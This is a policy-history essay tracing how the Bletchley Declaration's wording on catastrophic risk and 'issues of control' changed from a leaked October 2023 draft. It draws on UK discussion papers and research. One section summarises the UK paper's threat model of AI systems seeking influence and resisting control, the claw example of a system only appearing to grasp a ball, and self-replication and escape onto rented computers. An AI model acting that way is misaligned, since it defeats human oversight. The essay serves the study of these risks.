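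At the November hearing Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He said that the summit's approach put the burden on seven very large companies and spared small ones, and that anyone "building something unusually powerful" should expect "unusual scrutiny". Mian thought people had "massively oversold" the division between those concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential ones. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* recalled the same worry that the focus would be too narrow, but found that the programme left a lot of room for discussion. Clifford and Mian were defending their own work, and the declaration's wording could be narrow even if the programme was broad.

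### From shared people to authorship

Bengio's presence on the board does not show whether the scope paper drew on the Asilomar principles, which he had signed, or on later research. If he discussed the paper with the officials who wrote it, he could have described catastrophic risk in the terms of the 2017 principles, or misuse and misalignment in the terms of the paper he had co-written four months before. He could also have talked about laboratory access and left the wording to them. The evidence has to come from the texts, and the scope paper resembles the research of 2023 far more than it resembles the principles.

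The board also had only an indirect connection to the drafting. Its members advised the taskforce, whose main work was testing models, and the government announced their names only 18 days before it published the scope paper. The ministerial statement of 19 September assigns just one of them, Clifford, to "unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit".

The ideas could also have arrived in many other ways. GO-Science, the government's science office, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for its own study of frontier AI. From early September Clifford and Black were talking to other countries and to AI companies, and Donelan had met civil society groups. Mian told the committee that the civil servants who worked on the summit had also worked on the G7's AI process. The research papers were also public, so an official could have taken a phrase from one without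 meeting its authors.

Establishing authorship would require a dated draft showing someone's changes, correspondence about the wording, or an account by someone who drafted it. The scope paper lists no author. Clifford is the most likely channel for the language, because he spoke of uncontrollable systems and of weapons in June, had been working in the department since about the end of August, and used "misuse and issues of control" as a set phrase in November. But he credited the department's work to its civil servants, whom he called probably the best-qualified group of officials in the world on the international side of AI, and he did not tell the committee who had chosen the words.

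## The leaked draft of October 2023 and how negotiators changed it

Three weeks after publishing the scope paper, the British government had a draft communiqué, dated 16 October 2023, that used the word "catastrophic". On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted several passages from it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune also ran. The passages included early versions of the sentences on catastrophic harm and on control. The full draft has not become public, so only the quoted passages can be compared with the declaration.

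The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, printed many of the same passages but took them from Bloomberg, so its article is not independent confirmation. The declaration is better evidence that the leak was genuine. Its passage on transparency shares fourteen consecutive words with the leaked draft, from "provide" to "potentially", which nobody could have guessed almost two weeks in advance.

### Sixteen days from draft to declaration

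The October draft was probably not the first. A person familiar with the matter told Milligan and Deutsch that Sunak's administration was close to a final version, and Clifford and Black had been talking to other governments since early September. Some of the draft's wording may already have been a compromise, so it does not necessarily show what Britain originally wanted.

Another document seen by Bloomberg gave 25 October as the target for settling the wording, and officials seem to have met it. On that day the Austrian parliament received document 14673/23 from the Council of the European Union. The parliament's register lists it as *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023), and the full title ends with "Final version of the communiqué". The Council marked the document LIMITE, a label for papers it does not routinely release to the public, so outsiders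 cannot easily check it against the declaration.

On 27 October the member states' ambassadors decided to hold the EU's vote in writing. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) gave governments until 17:00 Brussels time on 30 October to vote yes or no. They could add statements, but the form had no space for amendments. The Council recorded that evening that all of them had voted yes.

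Six EU countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) also joined the declaration in their own names, while the other 21 took part only through the EU. The vote on the non-binding text followed an arrangement that the EU institutions' secretaries-general made in December 2017, after a court case. The ambassadors' file, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the communiqué of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), lists that arrangement among its related papers.

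The wording was probably settled by the time the EU vote opened. When the Council of the European Union (2024) approved the texts for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, it allowed later adjustments that did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions". The question put to governments in October 2023 contains no such permission. Negotiators therefore probably made nearly all the changes between 16 and 25 October, though they could have corrected a word or two later. The UK government (2023) described the agreement as reached "today" in its press release of 1 November, two days after the EU had finished voting.

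The declaration's web page was last updated on 13 February 2025, but a contributor to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion from the time of the summit, quoted the phrase on control exactly as it appears now.

### The draft beside the declaration

The table sets the passages quoted by Milligan and Deutsch beside the text published by the UK government.

| October draft, 16 October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 |
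|---|---|
| "For the common good, AI must be designed" | "for the good of all, AI should be designed" |
| "the 'frontier' of general-purpose AI" | "the 'frontier' of AI", followed by a definition |
| narrow AI "that could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | narrow AI "that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
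| "potential intentional misuse or issues of control" | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" |
| cases in which AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| capabilities "not fully understood" | capabilities "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
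| "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" | "AI systems which are unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

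The table is more reliable for replacements than for additions. Somebody must have changed the draft if the two texts have different words in the same place, but when the declaration continues past the quoted text, the reporters may have cut the quotation short. American newspapers put a full stop inside the quotation marks even if the original sentence goes on, so the draft could already have included "and are therefore hard to predict".

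### "Catastrophic" stayed and "dangerous" went

Negotiators changed only two of the 22 words in the draft's sentence on catastrophic harm. They kept "catastrophic", although Bloomberg had put "catastrophic harm" in its headline and every government involved had time to object. They also kept the words "either deliberate or unintentional", so the text already linked catastrophe to both sources of risk by 16 October.

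"Dangerous" appears four times in the quoted passages of the October draft and nowhere in the declaration. Negotiators replaced it every time, with "harmful" twice, "significant" once and "that cause harm" once, so the change looks deliberate. "Harmful" isn't much milder than "dangerous", so they may have objected to the expression "dangerous capabilities", a research term from earlier that year that the UK government had also used in its scope paper. Without that term, the declaration resembles the research papers of 2023 less closely than the draft does, and anyone who compares only the published text with those papers will underestimate the link.

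Negotiators also changed "most dangerous" capabilities to "most significant" in the sentence on catastrophe. It is almost true by definition that dangerous capabilities can cause harm, but a model's most significant capabilities might include ones people value, such as designing medicines or writing software. Read literally, the final wording is a bolder claim than the draft's because it attributes the potential for catastrophe to the capabilities that make the models important. Diplomats may well have chosen "significant" only because it sounds neutral.

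Negotiators may have changed "significant" harm to "serious" harm to avoid repetition, since adding "the most significant capabilities" would have put "significant" in the sentence twice. If so, the phrase "serious, even catastrophic" originated in the negotiations, not in an older text. The change also slightly raised the lower end of the scale of harm, because "serious" is a little stronger than "significant", which in official English can mean little more than "not trivial".

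In its scope paper, the UK government wrote of "significant harm, including the loss of life", and the October draft refers to "significant, even catastrophic" harm. British officials may have strengthened their own September phrase. No earlier text on AI is known to use the words "significant, even catastrophic", though a wider search might find one. The addition can be dated more precisely than most of the wording here, because "catastrophic" was missing from the scope paper on 25 September and present in the draft on 16 October.

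### The AI system stops being the agent

In the October draft, the sentence on control describes AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The verb "seek" suggests that the systems have aims of their own. This is the active route to loss of control, and the clause would fit into a description of the power-seeking tests that Shevlane and colleagues had proposed in May.

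The governments at Bletchley instead referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This phrase doesn't describe anyone acting, and the only intent it mentions is human. It is milder than the draft but also broader. A strict reader of the draft could have taken "issues of control" to mean only cases in which a system tries to gain influence. The declaration also covers a model that fails to follow an instruction because of a fault in its training, and it doesn't exclude a power-seeking system, whose behaviour would be out of line with human intent.

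Some readers noticed the omission without knowing the draft's wording. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a commentary on the declaration, remarked that the governments had stopped short of "directly alluding to AI takeover". It still found the wording slightly better than expected and gave it "maybe B+". The October draft had come close to such an allusion, though a system could increase its influence considerably without taking over.

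The most distinctive phrase in the passage, "alignment with human intent", probably entered the sentence after 16 October. The draft had a different clause in its place, so the phrase is not missing merely because reporters cut the quotation short. A negotiator looking for something less alarming than systems that seek influence would have found "aligned with our values and intentions" in the scope paper, which had been public for three weeks. Keeping "intentions" and dropping "our values" would have produced a phrase very like the final one. This is only a plausible reconstruction, since researchers and companies commonly used the words "alignment" and "intent".

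The draft already had "intentional misuse", so adding "unintended" gave the sentence the same contrast as the later one on catastrophe, which already had "deliberate or unintentional". The word also had a small political advantage, because it implied that no developer or government wants control to fail.

The comparison also shows that the missing verb in the declaration's next sentence dates from before 16 October. The draft already had "these issues are in part because" in the last part of a longer sentence, and negotiators kept the error when they split that sentence in two.

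### Hedges, duties and definitions

The leaked draft said that "the most significant of these risks arise from" misuse and issues of control, so governments that signed it would have agreed that these were the largest safety risks at the frontier. The declaration says that "substantial risks may arise from" them, which leaves room for other risks of the same size or larger. The draft already called misuse "potential", so by adding "may" the governments hedged the same claim twice.

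Negotiators also replaced "must" with "should" in the opening statement on how people ought to design and use AI, which in ordinary drafting turns a requirement into a recommendation. The practical difference is small because the declaration is not binding, but diplomats choose such words carefully because later negotiators quote them. The governments kept "must" in the statement that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", meaning from design to use. In the same opening, they changed "For the common good" to "for the good of all", which means the same thing. The draft's phrase matches the heading of the last Asilomar principle, "Common Good", but it is too ordinary to show a connection.

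Negotiators replaced "clear" with "appropriate" in the description of evaluation metrics, the measures people use to judge how safe a model is. An outsider can understand and apply a clear metric, whereas the government or company concerned decides which metrics are appropriate. "Appropriate" appears eight times in the declaration, not counting "context-appropriate", and it usually lets each country decide for itself.

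Some changes weakened the text, but at least one strengthened it by covering more companies. The draft placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers of capabilities that were "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous". The declaration places it on all "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" and singles out powerful and potentially harmful systems only "in particular". *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an article on the University of Southampton's website, praised the governments for underscoring the responsibilities of these "actors".

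The definition of the frontier may also have entered the passage during these nine days. The draft sentence mentions the frontier "of general-purpose AI" and then narrow AI. The published sentence has the scope paper's definition between the two, with its comparison to "today's most advanced models". The draft may have included the definition in another paragraph. If it did not, negotiators borrowed from the scope paper at least once, which makes it more plausible that they also took "alignment" and "intent" from it.

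Two British plans left little trace in the declaration. According to another of Bloomberg's sources, the UK wanted follow-up meetings every six months, but the governments committed only to "meeting again in 2024". The Seoul summit did take place just over six months later. The UK had also proposed that a panel of academics, nominated by the countries at the summit, write an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety. The declaration has a vaguer promise to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research". But the panel proposal was in a separate document, so Britain may never have meant it for the communiqué.

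### What the European Commission wanted

On the day the declaration was published, Fortune called it a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals with conflicting imperatives and legal systems". That describes the signatories fairly but does not show who changed which word. Milligan and Deutsch reported the aims of only one participant besides the British hosts, the European Commission. They wrote that it was pushing for a process of international collaboration on frontier safety. Britain had already made such a process one of its five objectives in September.

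The Commission also wanted the agreed approach to match the EU's own legislation, including a focus on misuse in cyberattacks and, as the reporters put it, "the ability for advanced systems to lose control". The phrase is muddled, but it evidently refers to people losing control of the systems. If the report is accurate, the Commission wanted both misuse and loss of control in the text, so it is an unlikely source of the softer wording on control.

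EU law is a more likely influence on the declaration's fifth paragraph, where the governments mention "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by level of risk. Bloomberg did not quote a draft version of this passage, so it could have been in the text before the Commission asked for any changes.

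### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October, two days after the date on the draft, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a conference on China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text, dated 20 October, as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Chinese ambassador to the United Nations then sent it to the secretary-general in a letter dated 23 October, two days before the target for settling the communiqué (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Chinese officials at the summit talks could therefore draw on approved language from their own president.

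Several of its themes also appear in the declaration:

- **Prediction.** A spokesperson referred to "hard-to-predict risks" in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and the initiative itself has "unpredictable risks". The declaration has "hard to predict".
- **Uses of AI.** China named "climate change and biodiversity conservation" among the challenges AI should help to tackle. The declaration lists biodiversity and climate, which Bloomberg did not mention in its summary of the draft's opportunities.
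- **Risk classes.** China called for "tiered and category-based management" of AI systems, which is close in idea to the "classifications and categorisations of risk" in the declaration.
- **Development.** China wanted help for developing countries to "bridge the gap in AI", and the governments at Bletchley wrote of bridging the digital divide and addressing "the development gap".

The resemblances are shared ideas at most, and each has another explanation. The scope paper described capabilities as "very difficult to predict" in September, before the Chinese spokesperson said anything similar, and the white paper had comparable wording in March. Bloomberg's summary of the opportunities may have been incomplete. The EU had as much reason as China to mention categories of risk. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also signed the declaration, and any of them could have asked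 for the passages on development.

In the initiative, Chinese officials wrote that research and development bodies should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", so China had no general objection to discussing human control. They placed that duty on people and organisations, though, and never described AI systems as seeking influence. A Chinese negotiator who wanted the communiqué to resemble the initiative might have asked to remove the draft's clause, but so might any official who thought it sounded like science fiction. The replacement doesn't seem to have come from China either, since the declaration refers to "human intent", whereas the initiative's standard for aligning AI development is "humanity's common values".

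The initiative contains neither "catastrophic" nor "dangerous", but negotiators kept the first word and cut the second. The absence of "dangerous" from the initiative therefore doesn't show that China had it cut. The initiative does mention "misuse and malicious use" by terrorists and criminal groups, so misuse was easy to agree on.

### The G7's draft principles

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part) was writing its own rules for AI developers at the same time. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines* reported that G7 ministers had already approved a draft when the European Commission opened a public consultation on it on 13 October. Officials working on the communiqué could therefore have seen the G7 draft. Mian told the House of Commons committee that the British civil servants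 who prepared the summit had also worked on the G7 process.

The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* covers some of the same topics. It warns organisations against systems that enable "criminal misuse" or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, and asks them to share information on "dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities". Its phrases "substantial risks" and "across the AI lifecycle" also appear in the declaration, where the first replaced the draft's "most significant" risks, but officials use both phrases constantly. The G7 principles mention neither catastrophe nor people losing control of AI, so they cannot have supplied the Bletchley language on either.

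The G7's guiding principles are more useful as a test of who objected to "dangerous". The G7 leaders issued the final version on 30 October (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023), the day the EU's vote on the communiqué closed. That version, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, still has the phrase "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". All seven countries and the EU also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, published two days later, from which the word "dangerous" had been removed.

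This suggests that the objection came from one of the 21 signatory countries outside the G7. But the two texts use "dangerous" differently. The G7 asked companies to report any dangerous capabilities they found, while the October draft would have had governments assert that AI models have dangerous capabilities, which could cause a catastrophe. A G7 government with large AI companies might have objected to the draft's wording even though it had accepted the G7's.

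Britain could also have made the change itself. It was the host and had circulated the draft, and hosts often revise a text to avoid an argument. If Britain did soften the communiqué, it probably did so to win signatures, since there is little sign that the government had abandoned the stronger ideas. According to The National, the summit's programme included a discussion of whether very advanced AI could thwart human oversight. On 25 October, the date of the "final version", the government published a discussion paper that still described systems with a disposition to reduce human control.

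### What Clifford said about the talks

Clifford discussed the negotiations in ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*. He had worked on the summit for only ten weeks, plus a two-week handover, and had spent part of that time in Beijing. He said that talking to officials and companies there about AI risk was more like "pushing on an open door" than he had expected, and that the risks people wanted to discuss were "extremely similar" to those in a post on an effective altruism forum. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI gave a presentation that covered autonomous replication and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

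Clifford did not know how much of this list one side had learned from the other. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, thought that the Chinese discussion derived largely from the Western one. If so, China's agreement to a text about misuse and control is less surprising, because its specialists had been reading the same research. China is also less likely to have found the draft's clause on control unfamiliar, though academy specialists and diplomats can want very different things.

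According to him, the summit had one layer meant to be "truly global" and another for Western countries, and the organisers had said from the start that they expected the global layer to be "thin". The declaration belonged to the global layer. Anyone who wanted a thin text that China would sign had good reason to drop the vivid clause about systems seeking influence and to keep the vague word "issues".

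Clifford also thought the timing had helped. In the autumn of 2023 China felt "very behind" in AI, partly because American export controls restricted its access to advanced chips, and he doubted that it would have agreed to even this much a few months later. He valued having "captured something in writing from that window of time". Schneider was less impressed and called Bletchley an easy case, since governments can easily agree that a new technology is important. The draft partly supports Schneider's view, because negotiators removed a ranking of the risks and a description of how control might fail, both of which would have been harder to agree on than the wording that replaced them.

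Clifford did not say who had asked for any particular word, and as far as is known, neither Black nor any other delegate has publicly said either. Milligan and Deutsch's unnamed sources described the state of the draft and the plans for the summit, but not individual governments' objections. It is not publicly known who removed "dangerous", who rewrote the clause on control or who replaced "must" with "should".

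Official files may show how negotiators changed the draft. The Council of the European Union lists a working paper, WK 13285/23, beside the ambassadors' decision, and a summary record of their meeting dated 10 November. Document 14673/23 would show whether the wording changed again after 25 October. Britain's science department presumably kept earlier drafts and other governments' comments. Anyone may request these under the Freedom of Information Act, but departments can withhold papers whose release would harm relations with other countries.

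## The UK discussion papers of 25 October 2023

On 25 October 2023, the negotiators' target date for settling the communiqué, the British government published a set of papers for delegates to discuss at Bletchley. The section on loss of control in the main paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), contains almost word for word the clause about AI systems seeking influence that negotiators had just cut from the October draft.

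### Who wrote and reviewed the papers

The main paper lists no authors, but its acknowledgements name eight outside reviewers. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, sat on the taskforce's advisory board and had been at Asilomar. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The others were Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, William Isaac of Google DeepMind, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute and John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York. According to the acknowledgements, the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration", and the paper represents neither their views nor government policy. The list is therefore not evidence that Narayanan agreed with the section on control or that Bengio wrote any of it.

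Two annexes came out with the main paper. The UK government's science office, GO-Science, wrote the first, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which also carries a notice that it is not government policy. Its contributors included the experts Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Shahar Avin and Jack Stilgoe, as well as officials from the science department and the Foreign Office. Annex B draws partly on intelligence assessments and covers security up to 2025, including how generative AI could help attackers, so it concerns misuse rather than loss of control.

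On 28 April 2025, officials added a third annex, a set of scenarios for 2030, to the government's web page for the papers. They also updated the online text of the main paper that day, but an October 2023 copy preserves the original wording of the section on control.

Ministers gave the papers more weight than the notices suggest. In the UK government press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), Michelle Donelan said Britain had become the first country "to formally summarise the risks". The release gives the publication date as 26 October, but the government's pages give 25 October.

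### How people could lose control

The UK government described a passive route to loss of control, in which people give control away, and an active one, in which AI systems take it. The passive route begins with ordinary automation. Organisations are handing more decisions to AI systems, often because the systems are cheaper than people or at least as effective. They do this even though systems already in use have caused harm in unexpected ways. For example, recommendation algorithms have increased the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms have misdiagnosed American patients.

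As the systems improve, competition gives companies more reason to use them, and people tend to trust them too much. In a Deloitte survey that the government cited, 43% of those who used generative AI wrongly believed its answers were always factually correct. The more the economy depends on AI, the harder it becomes to put people back in charge. Removing a system may also be risky if it has changed something, such as a financial market, in ways nobody understands. Society could then drift into acting against its long-term interests, although no developer intended it. The government compared this to climate change, which is difficult to stop even though many people recognise it.

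In the active route, an AI system must be both disposed and able to reduce human control. The disposition could come from a person, such as a bad actor who gives a system the objective of preserving itself. It could also come from a goal that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train an AI to grasp a ball with a claw, but the AI learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Many unintended goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere, so a more advanced system with such a goal might resist control without anyone telling it to.

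A bad actor who orders a system to escape human control is misusing it to bring about a loss of control, so the case falls on both sides of the declaration's division between misuse and control. The phrase "issues of control" in the October draft was broad enough to include this case. After negotiators added "unintended", the case fitted only under "intentional misuse".

The government was worried about AI being able to manipulate people, break into computer systems, and survive and copy itself online without help. It thought the AI systems of October 2023 showed early signs of some of these abilities, but not enough to pose a significant risk. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with that side considerably more often. No system could yet replicate and adapt on its own, though researchers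 had found that AI agents could do some of the necessary tasks.

A system that nobody can stop would be a catastrophic risk only if it had some control over other important systems, and the government's examples were military and financial ones. A program that had escaped onto a few rented computers and could not reach any important systems would be out of control but would do only limited damage.

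### How the government marked the disagreement

Officials repeatedly qualified this account. They opened the section by calling the risk "contested", and wrote that many experts think it very unlikely, while many others consider it a real possibility that could be "permanent and catastrophic". They called the active route "controversial" and added that even the experts who find it likely disagree about when it might happen. Some researchers doubt that anyone can judge such scenarios, and others see loss of control as the default result of the way AI is developing. After setting out the conditions for a catastrophe, the officials called it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

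The government was less even-handed in its choice of evidence. It cited Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the statement on extinction for the worried side, noting that more than 100 AI professors had signed the statement, but cited only one magazine article, twice, for the sceptics. It did explain in the introduction that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks". It also named an "overarching risk" there that people might stop trusting AI and so lose its benefits for good, which has little to do with machines escaping control.

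Almost none of this disagreement reached the declaration. The governments hedged by writing that there "is potential" for catastrophic harm, but they did not mention that many experts thought the danger remote or that some considered it a distraction. The declaration was a short joint statement with little room for such detail, but it gave a much stronger impression of agreement among experts than the discussion paper did.

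### GO-Science on existential risk

GO-Science used the word "existential", which the declaration avoids. It defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction or "societal collapse", and found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier systems could pose such a risk if people misuse them, fail to align them or control them inadequately. This is a cautious finding, since the same could be said of many dangers that nobody expects.

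For this risk to occur, a model would need some control over systems such as weapons or finance, and would have to manipulate them while defeating people's attempts to stop it. GO-Science listed three ways this might happen. A self-improving system might pursue its goals at humanity's expense and avoid being switched off. One company might get so far ahead that its model runs many vital systems, which then fail together. Or people might come to depend irreversibly on systems they do not fully understand. Only the first resembles the October draft's clause about systems seeking influence.

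According to the executive summary of the GO-Science paper, many experts consider an existential threat "highly unlikely". The paper also includes the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%, an alarming figure for extinction or collapse. GO-Science probably did not have that range in mind, because the body of the paper describes the same view as "very low likelihood", which is not a term on the yardstick.

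In the section, GO-Science wrote of ways in which AI could present "catastrophic or existential risks", the same four words that appear in the 21st Asilomar principle. The phrase may not have come from Asilomar, since writers on AI risk often pair the two adjectives. The works GO-Science cited for the sentence include one paper with "catastrophic" in its title and another with "existential", both much more recent than the principles.

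### The works cited on control and catastrophe

The notes to the main paper's section on control cite 42 different works:

- Expert opinion: an article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, an article on Hinton, a blog post by Bengio, the statement on extinction and a report of Russell's views (all 2023).
- Harm from systems already in use: *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a study of extremist content (2021), and articles on IBM's medical AI (2019) and on a patient whom doctors turned away (2021).
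- Reliance on AI: Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* (2023), Chan and colleagues on agentic algorithms (2023), the Deloitte survey (2023), Logg and colleagues (2019) and Suresh and colleagues (2020) on trust in algorithms, Perez and colleagues on language models' behaviour (2022), Brookings on treating robots as people (2021), the Guardian on Google's telephone assistant (2018), Passi and colleagues on overreliance (2022), Daníelsson and colleagues on finance (2022), and two undated posts, *What Failure Looks Like* and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*.
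- Bad actors: Bengio's list of questions and answers and his testimony to the US Senate (both 2023), Britain's counter-terrorism strategy (2023), a talk by Richard Sutton (2023), a Guardian article on accelerationism (2017) and the undated website of a related movement.
- Unintended goals: Casper and colleagues (2023), Ngo and colleagues (2022), Shah and colleagues (2022), Langosco and colleagues (2021), Pan and colleagues (2022), Krakovna and colleagues (2020), Amodei and colleagues (2017), Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Carlsmith on power-seeking AI (2022).
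- Capabilities: the US Federal Trade Commission on romance scams (2022), Skjuve and colleagues (2021) and a magazine article (2023) on chatbot companions, O'Gara on deception (2022), Jakesch and colleagues on opinionated models (2022), and Kinniment and colleagues on autonomous tasks (2023).

Of the 42, three date from 2017 or earlier, ten from 2018 to 2021, and 26 from 2022 or 2023. The notes give no date for the other three.

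GO-Science cited ten works in its passage on existential risk. Eight are from 2022 or 2023, counting the extinction statement, which is undated in the reference list. The other two, both from 2016, are about machines that let people interrupt them or switch them off. Two of the ten are also cited in the main paper. Counting those two once, the combined total is 50 works, of which five are from 2017 or earlier and 32 are from 2022 or 2023.

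Neither paper mentions Asilomar. The closest reference is a note citing a survey of ethical frameworks, which appears in the main paper's section on societal harms, not the one on control. However, some of the cited work is by people who were at Asilomar. Bostrom and Dario Amodei wrote or co-wrote two of the three oldest works cited in the main paper's section on control, and Russell co-wrote one of the papers on switching machines off. The counts are only weak evidence of where the ideas came from, because anyone writing about AI in 2023 would have cited mostly recent work. They do show that officials explained loss of control through research, news and blog posts, without relying on any earlier declaration of principles.

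### Wording shared with the communiqué

The October draft is dated nine days before the discussion papers, and the "final version" of the communiqué has the same date as the papers. The published papers therefore cannot be the source of either text, but their working versions could be, since officials had been writing for some time. GO-Science did its research between April and September, and according to a note in the main paper, someone consulted Google DeepMind's website on 27 September, nineteen days before the date on the draft.

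| Communiqué | Discussion papers |
|---|---|
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" (October draft) | future systems "will seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" (main paper) |
| "alignment with human intent" (declaration) | "alignment with human values and intent" (GO-Science) |
| capabilities "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" (declaration) | risks that are "complex and hard to predict" (main paper) |
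| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" (October draft) | "potentially catastrophic consequences" (main paper) |

The texts in the first row share ten consecutive words, from "seek" to "control". Neither the scope paper nor the research papers of May and July match the draft's clause nearly as closely, and the shared wording is almost certainly not a coincidence. Bloomberg quoted the clause on 19 October, so the discussion paper could in principle have taken it from the news. But eight of the ten words, from "increase" onwards, occur together five times in the main paper, and the section's division into two routes depends on the idea they express. Officials are unlikely to have rebuilt a long section in six days around a clause that negotiators were removing. More probably, the communiqué's drafters took the clause from a working version of the paper, or both texts drew on the same internal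 briefing.

The idea behind the clause appeared earlier, in Christiano's 2019 post *What Failure Looks Like*. In the first part of the post, people gradually lose control of a society run by systems that pursue the wrong measures of success. In the second, "influence-seeking" systems gain power for themselves. The main paper has the same two parts in the same order, cites the post in its account of the first, and had Christiano as a reviewer. Given the shared structure and a little shared wording, the clause in the October draft may well go back to him, though an official or another researcher could have passed the idea on.

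The second row is relevant to the phrase that replaced the clause. Deleting "values and" from GO-Science's words gives exactly "alignment with human intent". The scope paper's "aligned with our values and intentions" is less close, since every important word differs. Officials from the science department and the Foreign Office had contributed to the GO-Science paper, so people close to the talks could have known its phrase before it was public. But the phrase is much less distinctive than the one about influence. OpenAI had used both "human values" and "human intent" in 2022 to describe the aim of its alignment research, and many researchers wrote in similar terms.

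The British government also used the milder description. Its press release announcing the main paper explained loss of control as systems acting autonomously in a way that "does not align with our intentions or values", while the paper itself describes systems as seeking influence. A British drafter who needed to replace the clause could have switched from the paper's description to the press release's.

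The main paper gives the reasoning behind the word "therefore" in the Declaration's statement on prediction. The developers of a frontier model specify only how it learns. The result is hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to ideas people can recognise, so the developers have little understanding of why the model behaves as it does and find it hard to predict what it will do. This reasoning was already widespread, though, and Oliver Dowden had used a short version of it at the United Nations in September.

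The papers are least useful for tracing "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Neither contains that phrase or the October draft's "significant, even catastrophic". The main paper uses "catastrophic" three times in its text, always about loss of control and never about biological weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. The communiqué, both before and after the negotiations, extends the word to misuse by describing the harm as "either deliberate or unintentional".

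### A parallel warning, Sunak's speech and the reactions

On 24 October, a day before the discussion papers, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper for policymakers. They warned of large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. The government's main paper covers the same three subjects in the same order. The resemblance is unsurprising, since three of the co-authors had been involved in the government's work. Bengio had reviewed the main paper, Hinton had contributed to the GO-Science annex, and David Krueger had been helping the taskforce plan its research.

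But Bengio, Hinton and colleagues went much further than the government. They wrote that unchecked AI could lead to large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, and they wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper came too late to influence the October draft and could have reached negotiators only on the last day of the talks. It also used the phrase "loss of control", while the communiqué already used "issues of control".

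In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, Rishi Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology before turning to its dangers (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023), he said the government's new assessments offered a "stark warning" and repeated the call to treat the risk of extinction as a global priority.

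Sunak's list of dangers, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak*, began with misuse: chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks and fraud. It ended with "even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely", through what some call superintelligence. Misuse again came first, and "even" again introduced the worst case. But Sunak linked loss of control to a hypothetical superintelligence, as the Stanford researchers quoted in the 2015 research agenda had done, whereas the communiqué attributed issues of control to frontier models. He also spoke after the negotiators' deadline, so his speech can't have supplied the communiqué's wording.

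Sunak added that the risks were nothing to lose sleep over, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. The experts in that article thought the government was still paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to the harm AI was already doing. The government had partly anticipated this criticism. Its main paper had a section on bias, lost jobs and unreliable information, and GO-Science had warned that it would be inefficient to neglect clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable future ones.

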